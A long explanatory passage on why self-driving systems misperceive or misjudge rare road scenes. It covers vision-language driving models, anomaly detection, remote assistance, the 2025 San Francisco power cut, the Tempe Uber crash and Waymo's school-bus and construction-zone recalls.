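Suppose the reasoning for the closed lane is to slow down and steer slightly left, then hold speed and go straight. If the path holds speed and goes straight throughout, two of the four actions match, so the score is 0.5.

Depending on the model, at least one of the four actions failed to match in 50% to 97% of scenes. These rates overstate the problem, because one mismatch is enough for a scene to be counted. If each action matched 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would match in only 41% of scenes. A path that shifts 0.45 metres to the left also counts as a mismatch with "steer slightly left", although a passenger would hardly notice the difference.

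To compare each model's reasoning with its path, Wagner and colleagues fed its stated actions into a simple mathematical model of a car and scored the result. Eight of the ten reasoning models scored better this way, and the researchers describe the problem in those models as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder". The other two, Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, produced paths that were better than their stated actions.

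Some of the improvement may also come from a better way of turning decisions into paths. Wagner and colleagues tuned the car model on expert driving from the same dataset, so that "steer slightly left" produced a realistic movement for these roads. The reasoning models were not tuned this way, and the general ones had to write out 25 pairs of coordinates as text. Even so, the improvement suggests that several of these models choose sensible actions more often than their paths indicate.

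The written reasoning also had little influence on the path. When Wagner and colleagues removed it, Alpamayo 2's score went from 5.06 to 5.10. When they changed a setting so that the two Alpamayo models produced nonsense text, the paths got only moderately worse. An engineer who reads "slowing for the closed lane" in a log therefore can't assume that's why the car slowed.

### Forgetting while learning to drive

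A VLM needs driving data to learn distances and manoeuvres, but training on that data can erase some of the knowledge that made the VLM attractive. The MiMo-Embodied team similarly found that training on driving data alone made their model worse at affordances. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on rare road scenes.

They first needed a way to find such scenes in 15 driving datasets. A language model listed what each image contained, and each item received a rarity value, roughly:

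rarity = log(number of images / number of images containing the item)

With natural logarithms, something that appears in 10 of 100,000 images has a rarity of 9.2, and something that appears in half of them has one of 0.7. Mao and colleagues added up the rarity values for each image, with a correction for long lists, and chose 1,000 of the highest-scoring images by hand. They then asked models to name the objects worth noticing. A language model gave each object 1 point if the answer mentioned it clearly, 0.5 if it did so vaguely and 0 if it did not mention it.

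The general model InternVL3-8B scored 55.2%, and RecogDrive-8B, a driving model built from it, scored 41.3%, about three quarters as much. In one scene, RecogDrive-8B missed kerbs and rocks that InternVL3-8B had recognised, and it planned an unsafe path. The other driving models kept between 30% and 71% of their original models' scores. Models trained on several datasets generally lost less than models trained on only one.

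Engineers often try to limit forgetting by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. When Mao and colleagues did this with six general models, the models kept only 43% to 71% of their score. A version that selects among several sets of extra weights and learned prompts, according to the scene and the question, did better. With it, a small Qwen model kept 79% of its score, compared with 64% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its score on traffic questions rose from 28.7 to 41.0.

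The test measures what a model mentions, which may not be everything it recognises. Driving datasets mostly describe things that affect the driver, so a fine-tuned model may have learned to leave out geese beside the road even if it can still recognise them. Asking directly whether there are geese in the picture would help to distinguish this from a loss of recognition. If the model answered correctly, it could still recognise geese, although the car might not be using that ability when driving.

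### Slow reasoning in a fast car

Huang and colleagues compared two versions of nuVLA that had learned from the same kind of reasoning, only one of which wrote out its reasoning before planning. On the same graphics card, the version that wrote its reasoning took 1,712 milliseconds per scene and the other took 202. A car at 30 mph travels 23 metres in the longer time and less than 3 metres in the shorter. The slower version didn't plan better, scoring 70.2 against 70.9.

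One solution is to use reasoning only during training, as the faster nuVLA does. *UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance, takes a similar approach with video. During training, part of the model learns to generate the video the cameras will record next, which is meant to teach the model cause and effect. That part needs a lot of computing power, but engineers can switch it off in the car without affecting the planner.

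The other solution is to run a slow model and a fast one side by side, as Waymo does with its VLM and its quicker sensor fusion. Suppose the slow model takes 1.7 seconds and the fast one 0.2 seconds. The fast model makes about eight plans for each assessment from the slow one. If a burning vehicle is visible from 200 metres away, a car at 30 mph has 15 seconds before it gets there, enough for the slow model to make eight assessments.

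A child who runs out after a ball may leave the driver only a second to react. Yu and colleagues use the ball as an example of why cars need reasoning, but slow reasoning may come too late here. They consider the conflict between slow reasoning and fast control unresolved. A fast model could learn this particular response from enough examples, but that brings back the problem of collecting data for every rare case.

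In a two-model system, the fast model may also not use what the slow one provides. The Alpamayo models planned at least as well without their written reasoning, and a planner could similarly learn to ignore a VLM's warnings, especially if those warnings rarely mattered in training.

Results from the road would help settle the question, but Waymo hasn't reported how often its VLM's signals are right. Motional planned to choose the winners of a public nuReasoning challenge in December 2026. The challenge may produce better models, but it will still test them on recordings. A company with a VLM in its cars could replay its own rare scenes without the VLM's signal and count how often the planned path gets worse.

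## What happens when a system meets something it does not recognise?

A learned system that encounters something unfamiliar usually gives it a familiar label, often with high confidence. Engineers can add a detector that warns of unfamiliar input, but if such input is very rare, almost all the alarms will be false. They can also make the car avoid anything solid, and slow down, stop or request human help when it is unsure. These measures suit a single car that encounters a sofa in the road, but they worked badly in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut affected hundreds of Waymo cars at once.

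### Confident and wrong

Suppose a detector has only three classes (pedestrian, cyclist and car) and a deer steps into the road. The last layer of the network gives each class a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

If a detector whose only classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car gives a deer scores of 6, 2 and 1 for those classes, it reports a pedestrian with 98% confidence. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the detector cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Engineers can add a class for all other objects, but no set of training examples covers them all.

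Softmax's output also doesn't reflect how strong the evidence is, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −2, −6 and −7 give the same 98%. Training doesn't correct this, since it rewards the network only for telling the known classes apart. If a narrow, upright shape was enough to separate pedestrians from cars, training didn't teach the network to separate pedestrians from deer.

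A classifier can be more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging tests, includes a classifier for surgical instruments. When it labelled something a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from another dataset. Most of the unfamiliar images were closer to graspers than to any other class by the network's internal measurements.

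### Detecting the unfamiliar

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the classifier's highest probability is low. It misses the deer, which got 98%.

Another option is to calculate an energy score from the raw scores:

energy = −log(sum of e^(score) over all classes)

The deer's energy is −6.0, while the weaker scores of −2, −6 and −7 give an energy of +2.0. Higher energy means weaker evidence for every known class, so this detector separates two cases that softmax treats alike. It still fails to flag the deer as unfamiliar if ordinary pedestrians also have an energy of about −6.

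Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes from an image before it assigns a class. If pedestrians average 10 on some feature with a standard deviation of 2, an object that measures 18 is four standard deviations away and probably something else. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, apply a more elaborate version to street images:

1. Two large pretrained networks compute features for each patch of the image. One is better at recognising large objects and the other keeps more local detail.
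2. Three small models, trained on ordinary streets, estimate how likely those features are for each of 19 known classes.
3. Each model adds up the likelihoods, weighted by how common each class is. A low total marks the patch as suspicious.
4. The system puts the three results on a common scale and combines them.
5. A segmentation model called SAM3 outlines the objects, and the system averages the scores within each outline so that it flags whole objects and not scattered patches.
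6. The system cancels any alarm where SAM3 finds road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky.

The last step removes false alarms, such as those caused by a drawing on the road. It could also remove correct alarms if SAM3 classed floodwater as road or a fallen branch as vegetation.

A further approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree:

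disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty, and a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose five networks give an object a 90%, 20%, 70%, 10% and 60% chance of being a pedestrian. Their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but the individual predictions have an average entropy of about 0.7 bits. The difference of 0.3 bits measures the networks' disagreement, and suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. If all five give 50%, the disagreement is zero, and the image itself is probably ambiguous. Five networks need about five times the computing power of one, and because they learned from the same data, they may all mistake a deer for a pedestrian.

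*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many out-of-distribution detectors measure whether an input produces unconfident predictions or unusual features, when engineers want to know whether it comes from the training distribution. Neither measure would flag a deer that produces ordinary pedestrian features. The best way to measure distance between features also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which engineers don't know in advance.

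### How good are road-anomaly detectors?

A common measure for detectors of unfamiliar inputs is AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. On the unfamiliar surgical images in *OpenMIBOOD*, detectors based on the classifier's output averaged 34%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the area under the precision-recall curve, essentially the average precision (AP) used for object detectors, is more informative when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Road tests usually report AP together with FPR95, the share of normal pixels that the detector wrongly flags when its alarm threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels.

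The table shows results compiled in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) for its detector and earlier ones. AnomalyTrack contains larger anomalies anywhere in the scene, while ObstacleTrack and Lost & Found focus on small obstacles on the road. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95.

| Detector | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack | Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 / 40.8% | 5.0 / 12.7% | – |
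| RbA (2023) | 90.9 / 11.6% | 91.8 / 0.5% | 70.8 / 6.3% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 / 2.0% | 93.2 / 0.2% | 74.8 / 2.7% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 / 54.3% | 88.9 / 0.3% | 93.6 / 0.5% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 / 2.5% | 90.6 / 0.07% | 77.8 / 11.6% |

Anomaly detectors have improved a great deal since 2022, but none of them is best on every benchmark. PixOOD leads on Lost & Found, but on AnomalyTrack it wrongly flags more than half of the normal pixels when set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

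The tests are also small. According to *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025), AnomalyTrack has 110 images, ten of them for validation, and another common benchmark, RoadAnomaly, has 60. A difference of a few tenths of a point therefore means little. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that the usual scoring also ignores pixels outside the road area, such as those on buildings, sky and vegetation, where false alarms could still make a car brake.

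Even a tiny pixel error rate can be a nuisance. A Lost & Found image has about 2.1 million pixels, and 0.07% of them would fill a square 38 pixels wide. A filter could remove scattered errors, but a single patch of them in the car's lane would look like an obstacle.

Mu and colleagues argue that most detectors respond to unfamiliar textures and so overlook familiar objects in the wrong place. A traffic cone in the middle of a lane is dangerous, but it has the same texture as a harmless one at the roadside. The researchers made over 6,000 training images by moving ordinary street objects onto the road. The detector trained on these images relies more on the layout of the scene, which they say makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. That would explain its weaker result on the Lost & Found benchmark.

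### One real alarm in a thousand

Suppose that one scene in 100,000 is truly novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel scenes and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. Ten million scenes then include 100 novel ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises about 100,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is:

95 / (95 + 99,999) = 0.095%, or about one in a thousand

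The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001% for half of the alarms to be correct. Catching more of the novel scenes barely helps, because at a 1% false alarm rate, even a detector that caught all 100 would be correct in only one alarm in a thousand.

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a car reacts only when both detectors raise an alarm, and their errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01% and the pair still catches 90% of novel scenes. About one alarm in 12 is then correct. In practice, the errors may not be independent, since the same odd shadow could trigger both detectors.

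Whether one real case in a thousand alarms is good enough depends on how the car responds. Saving the recording for engineers has almost no downside. Slowing down slightly makes sense if it prevents more than a thousand times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false alarm. Braking hard on a freeway needs far better evidence, because a needless stop can cause a crash.

The rate of novel scenes also varies by place and time. During a flood or a power cut, a large share of a city's scenes may be unusual, so a far higher proportion of alarms are correct, but they all come at once.

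### Avoiding what the car cannot name

With an occupancy map, a car can drive around a sofa without identifying it. If an object is moving, the car also has to predict where the object will go. It can do this with scene flow, the 3D motion of each lidar point from one sweep to the next. If a cluster of points moves 50 cm in a tenth of a second, after correction for the car's own motion, the object is travelling at 5 metres per second. At that velocity, it will be about 10 metres further on in two seconds. The car can calculate this without identifying the object as a deer or a shopping cart.

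Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *UniFlow* whether this skill carries over to unfamiliar vehicles and sensors. They trained existing scene-flow networks on three datasets recorded by cars, mainly in cities (Argoverse 2, Waymo and nuScenes), and tested the networks on TruckScenes, a dataset recorded mainly on highways by a truck with different lidar sensors. The main measure divides the error by the object's speed, so a perfect model would score 0 and one that always predicted no motion would score 1.

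One network also assigned each lidar point to one of four broad classes, so that motion could be compared with labels. The table shows the network's results on TruckScenes.

| Training data | Motion error | Class overlap (mIoU) | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruckScenes | 0.462 | 64.6% | 95.3% |
| The three car datasets | 0.288 | 40.5% | 66.1% |

The network that had never trained on TruckScenes estimated motion better than the one trained on it, but its labels were much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this is because motion follows the same physics everywhere, while each dataset defines its labels differently. For example, a bicycle in Waymo's data includes its rider, but one in nuScenes doesn't.

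Combining the datasets lowered the overlap score on Waymo's own data from 79.1% to 64.0% because the combined model gets a zero for an "other" class that the Waymo-only model's average leaves out. Overlap rose for cars, pedestrians and the class that includes cyclists. The combined model therefore labelled all three of its training datasets well but the unseen one poorly.

The motion result also has limits. The average error rose from 15.6 to 24.7 centimetres, because the car datasets contain few fast vehicles and errors on fast vehicles are large. In the main test on TruckScenes, the best multi-dataset model still missed about half of pedestrians' motion, although models trained on TruckScenes itself missed more. In a separate long-range test, the error beyond 100 metres was 1.3, which is worse than assuming that nothing moved.

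These networks also need labelled objects, because they learn motion from 3D boxes that people have drawn and tracked over time. If annotators never boxed shopping carts, a rolling cart may be labelled as stationary background in the training data. The EulerFlow method needs no boxes, but it takes more than 24 hours to process each scene.

### Where avoidance fails

Floodwater is flat, so an occupancy map can show an open road where the water is a metre deep. Smoke and steam can reflect enough lidar pulses to look like a wall, and they can also hide a stopped car. Rain can produce stray points. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a network trained on a single dataset detected motion in such points, while the version trained on several datasets did not.

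To avoid braking for a plastic bag blowing across a freeway, a self-driving car has to recognise the bag or tell that it is empty.

Hand signals cause a different kind of failure, because an occupancy map can be completely accurate and still not capture what they mean. It shows a police officer's raised arm as a small filled volume in the right place, which is enough for the car to avoid the officer but not to work out that it should wait.

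### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

Slowing down is the mildest fallback. According to the Highway Code, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 12 metres from 20 mph, so slowing by 10 mph nearly halves the stopping distance.

A car can also stop, ideally out of traffic, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. Stopping works well when a side street is blocked, but poorly when the car is uncertain in the fast lane of a freeway. A car also needs to stop when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. If a car that isn't designed for fog runs into it, the car has to detect the fog and find a place to pull over while its sensors are getting worse. A company can avoid this by withdrawing its cars before bad weather arrives, but not when conditions change suddenly.

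The remaining option is for the vehicle to ask a person for help remotely. In early 2026, self-driving companies described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox and Waymo described similar behaviour. At all three companies, the human gives advice and the vehicle's software decides whether to follow it. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

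*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that these plans assume a vehicle can pull off the road without human guidance. That is doubtful when the vehicle requested help because its software doesn't understand the road ahead.

Koopman lists four conditions that remote assistance has to meet:

1. The car must request help when it needs it. Koopman considers this far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases. The detector that was 98% sure of its pedestrian would not have requested help with the deer.
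2. The assistant must understand the situation. That may mean reviewing earlier footage, for example to find out whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit by the car.
3. The assistant must have enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer.
4. The company must limit the assistants' own mistakes through training and monitoring. If a car requests help because it can't tell whether a light is red, it can't check the answer.

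The companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. His office disputes this, citing a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. About half of the agents were in the Philippines. A signal typically took 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre abroad. These delays matter less than the time an agent needs to look at the scene and reply, but Waymo says only that this takes seconds.

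Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers. None of the seven companies Markey questioned would disclose how often their vehicles request help, so outsiders can't tell whether 70 agents have much spare capacity.

Because of the base-rate problem, a car can't request help whenever something looks odd. Suppose 3,000 cars used the imaginary detector with 1% false alarms, and each car assessed a new scene every ten seconds. Together they would send about 10,800 false requests an hour. Each of the 70 agents would receive one every 23 seconds, while the whole fleet would have only about ten real cases an hour. Companies therefore have to set a stricter threshold for requests, so cars handle more of the unfamiliar scenes alone.

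Delays grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. If agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour and 10,000 arrive, the queue grows by 1,600 an hour. After an hour, a car that sends a new request waits about 11 minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion.

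According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, the company began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, so some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

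Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic queues.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a harsher account of a public hearing in March 2026. It writes that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably the number of stops, not cars. Its count of at least 63 retrievals fits Waymo's figures. At the hearing, Waymo apologised but declined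 to say how long stranded cars had blocked traffic.

The cars usually recognised that the traffic lights were out, so perception was not the main problem. Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman as calling the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo had designed the confirmation requests during its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. This cautious rule causes little disruption when one signal fails, but it contributed to gridlock when hundreds of cars applied it at once.

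Human drivers react to a dark traffic signal in different ways, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, so the cars tend to make the same mistake. Koopman calls this a common-cause failure in Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* Even if 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope, 20 are in trouble at the same moment. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that stalled robotaxis blocked one another, so a remote agent who treats each car separately may be unable to clear the jam. The power outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so remote help can fail completely.

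Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both changes are better suited to another power cut than to an earthquake, when roads, buildings and networks might fail together. Koopman recommends a full rehearsal in the city, like the emergency exercise that American airports must hold every three years.

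San Diego's transit agency cited the outage when it objected to Waymo's expansion plans, but staff at the California Public Utilities Commission ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review. They did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and approved the expansion on 14 August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

### When a robot can stop, and when it can't

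A robot arm that meets an unfamiliar object on a kitchen counter can usually stop and wait for help without the situation getting worse. Amazon's shelf-filling robot can likewise pause while holding an item between its paddles.

Stopping is riskier when the robot is holding something up. If a safety system cuts all power, a suction gripper may drop its load. An arm that stays powered can keep its grip, but it can also keep a person's hand trapped. Safety engineers therefore choose between cutting power at once, braking before cutting power, and stopping with the power on. Stopping while pouring boiling water is unsafe with any of these methods.

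A humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it falls if it loses power. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 16 mph.

Industrial robots have long relied on safety measures that don't require them to recognise anything. The main international standard, ISO 10218, which was last revised in 2025, covers two that are useful around people. One is to keep a minimum distance. In simplified form:

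distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + safety margin

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to brake. With a margin of 20 cm, the stop must be triggered when the person is 1.09 metres away. A laser scanner can trigger it when anything comes within that distance, so the stop doesn't depend on a neural network recognising the person.

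The other measure is to limit how hard the robot can hit someone. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, treats the body as a spring and gives a maximum speed:

speed = F / √(m × k)

F is the largest force allowed, k is the stiffness of the part of the body that is hit, and m combines the moving masses of the robot and the person. For a brief impact on the chest, F is 280 newtons and k is 25,000 newtons per metre. If m is 8 kg, the speed limit is 0.63 metres per second, or about 1.4 mph. A robot arm can do useful work at that speed but a car can't, which is one reason cars depend more on perception.

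These limits protect people from the robot's body better than from what it is holding. A kitchen knife or a pan of hot oil can injure someone with very little force, so the robot still has to know what is in its gripper. The figures in ISO/TS 15066 are also for adult workers, not toddlers.

Humanoids fit these rules poorly because an emergency stop can make them fall on someone. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance. A humanoid can kneel or sit before it cuts its power, but only if its joints work and it can use its sensors to find a clear patch of floor.

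## What do robotaxi recalls and crashes show about perception failures?

In the best-documented robotaxi failures, the car's sensors detected the object in time, but the software then mislabeled it or drew the wrong conclusion from a correct label. For example, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove past them while the lights were still on.

Most of the evidence comes from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and determines their causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and companies must file a report with the agency when they recall cars or their software. A software recall is usually an update, which the company has sometimes installed before filing the report.

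### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph with a safety operator at the wheel. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed how the software labelled Herzberg and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
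|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

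The software estimated an object's motion from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed, and then usually treated the object as stationary. When Herzberg was labelled a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, the software predicted that she would continue along her lane and stay to the car's left. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

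At a typical walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, Herzberg would have moved nearly 6 metres across the road between the first detection and the moment the software first placed her partly in the car's lane. A tracker that kept her past positions whenever her label changed could have detected that she was crossing.

The Highway Code's figures imply that a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 43 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.2 seconds at that speed. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, because false alarms could make the car brake unnecessarily, so the car began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

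Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The company told investigators that in a simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. People cross outside crosswalks every day, although it is unusual for someone to do so at night while pushing a bicycle.

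### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers must stop until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

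Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the filing for a recall of 3,067 vehicles:

1. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
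4. The car then moved off to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

On this account, the car's software correctly identified the bus and the need to yield, so even a perfect detector would not have prevented the failure. The software mispredicted what the bus was about to do and gave a courtesy priority over a law.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), was collecting evidence from its bus cameras. The district's lawyers counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

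Five of the 19 passes came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, since Waymo did not finish updating the fleet until 17 November. But in its filing, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so the fault may not explain every pass the district recorded.

Waymo declined the district's demand that it stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company announced the recall on 5 December and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Waymo filed the recall report five days later and stated that no collisions had resulted.

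### Seven buses in a parking lot

Pickford, a district police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo's cars change how they drive only when the company releases new software.

In December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars to record the buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The aim was apparently to improve recognition, according to the Texas Tribune. If so, the exercise did not address the cause given in the recall filing, where the car had already recognised the bus. It could still have helped with buses whose lights or stop arms were hard to see, though a parking lot lacks the traffic and children of a real stop.

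An incident the following month suggests that recognition was a problem too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that approached a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

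The software requested help with an uncertain case, as engineers would want, and the assistant made the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, three of them before the car requested help. A model that learned by copying the traffic around it would therefore have had poor examples.

### Did the fix work?

The passes continued. Education Week (2026) reports that by late January the Austin district had documented 23 and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA began a recall query, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished the fix.

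That proves the fix did not end the problem, but it is little evidence of whether the fix helped. Suppose the faulty software ran for nine school weeks, with 1.5 passes a week, and the fixed software ran for 30 weeks. Even if the fix halved the rate, there would be about 14 passes before it and 22 after.

In Austin, the rate does seem to have fallen. The district recorded 19 passes in about 13 weeks up to 20 November and only four more by late January, about 0.7 per school week excluding holidays. Four incidents are too few to be sure. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) could not confirm this. NHTSA treats its total count as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate for the whole fleet.

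### Is a school bus in the long tail?

School buses run on every school day in almost every American town, so they are not in the long tail. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so school buses were probably not an edge case with too few training examples either. Waymo wrote in its recall filing that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Earlier software had the same rule about priority vehicles but not this fault, so the failure looks like a side effect of a change made for other reasons.

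Some encounters may still have been unusual. The Atlanta car came out of a side street beside the bus, and one Austin incident involved a bus on a special-needs route. If Waymo's cars met 1,500 stopped buses a week in Austin, 1.5 passes a week would be one failure in a thousand, and those failures might share some rare feature. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With the answer, the agency could calculate the real failure rate and see whether the failures cluster around particular layouts.

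Whatever the answer, a fleet this large can turn a small failure rate on a common scene into a weekly event.

### Cones, ramps and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems on freeways began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when one of its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The dates and counts come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing for a recall of 3,871 vehicles.

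According to the filing, the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs, but it is unclear whether their software missed or misread them. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. If the second cause applies, a car could have detected the cones and still driven between them to avoid another hazard. It is unclear how many of the seven cars did so.

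Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events. It told Self Driving Cars 360 that it had found "an area of improvement" (*Waymo restricts freeway rides after robotaxis enter work zones*). Its update improved recognition of construction zones, weighed them more heavily against other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

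Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's documents for a second freeway recall list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and citing repeated entries into construction zones where people were working.

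According to the Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, the department has evidence that three cars entered construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding back traffic. Rivers adds that the fourth car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

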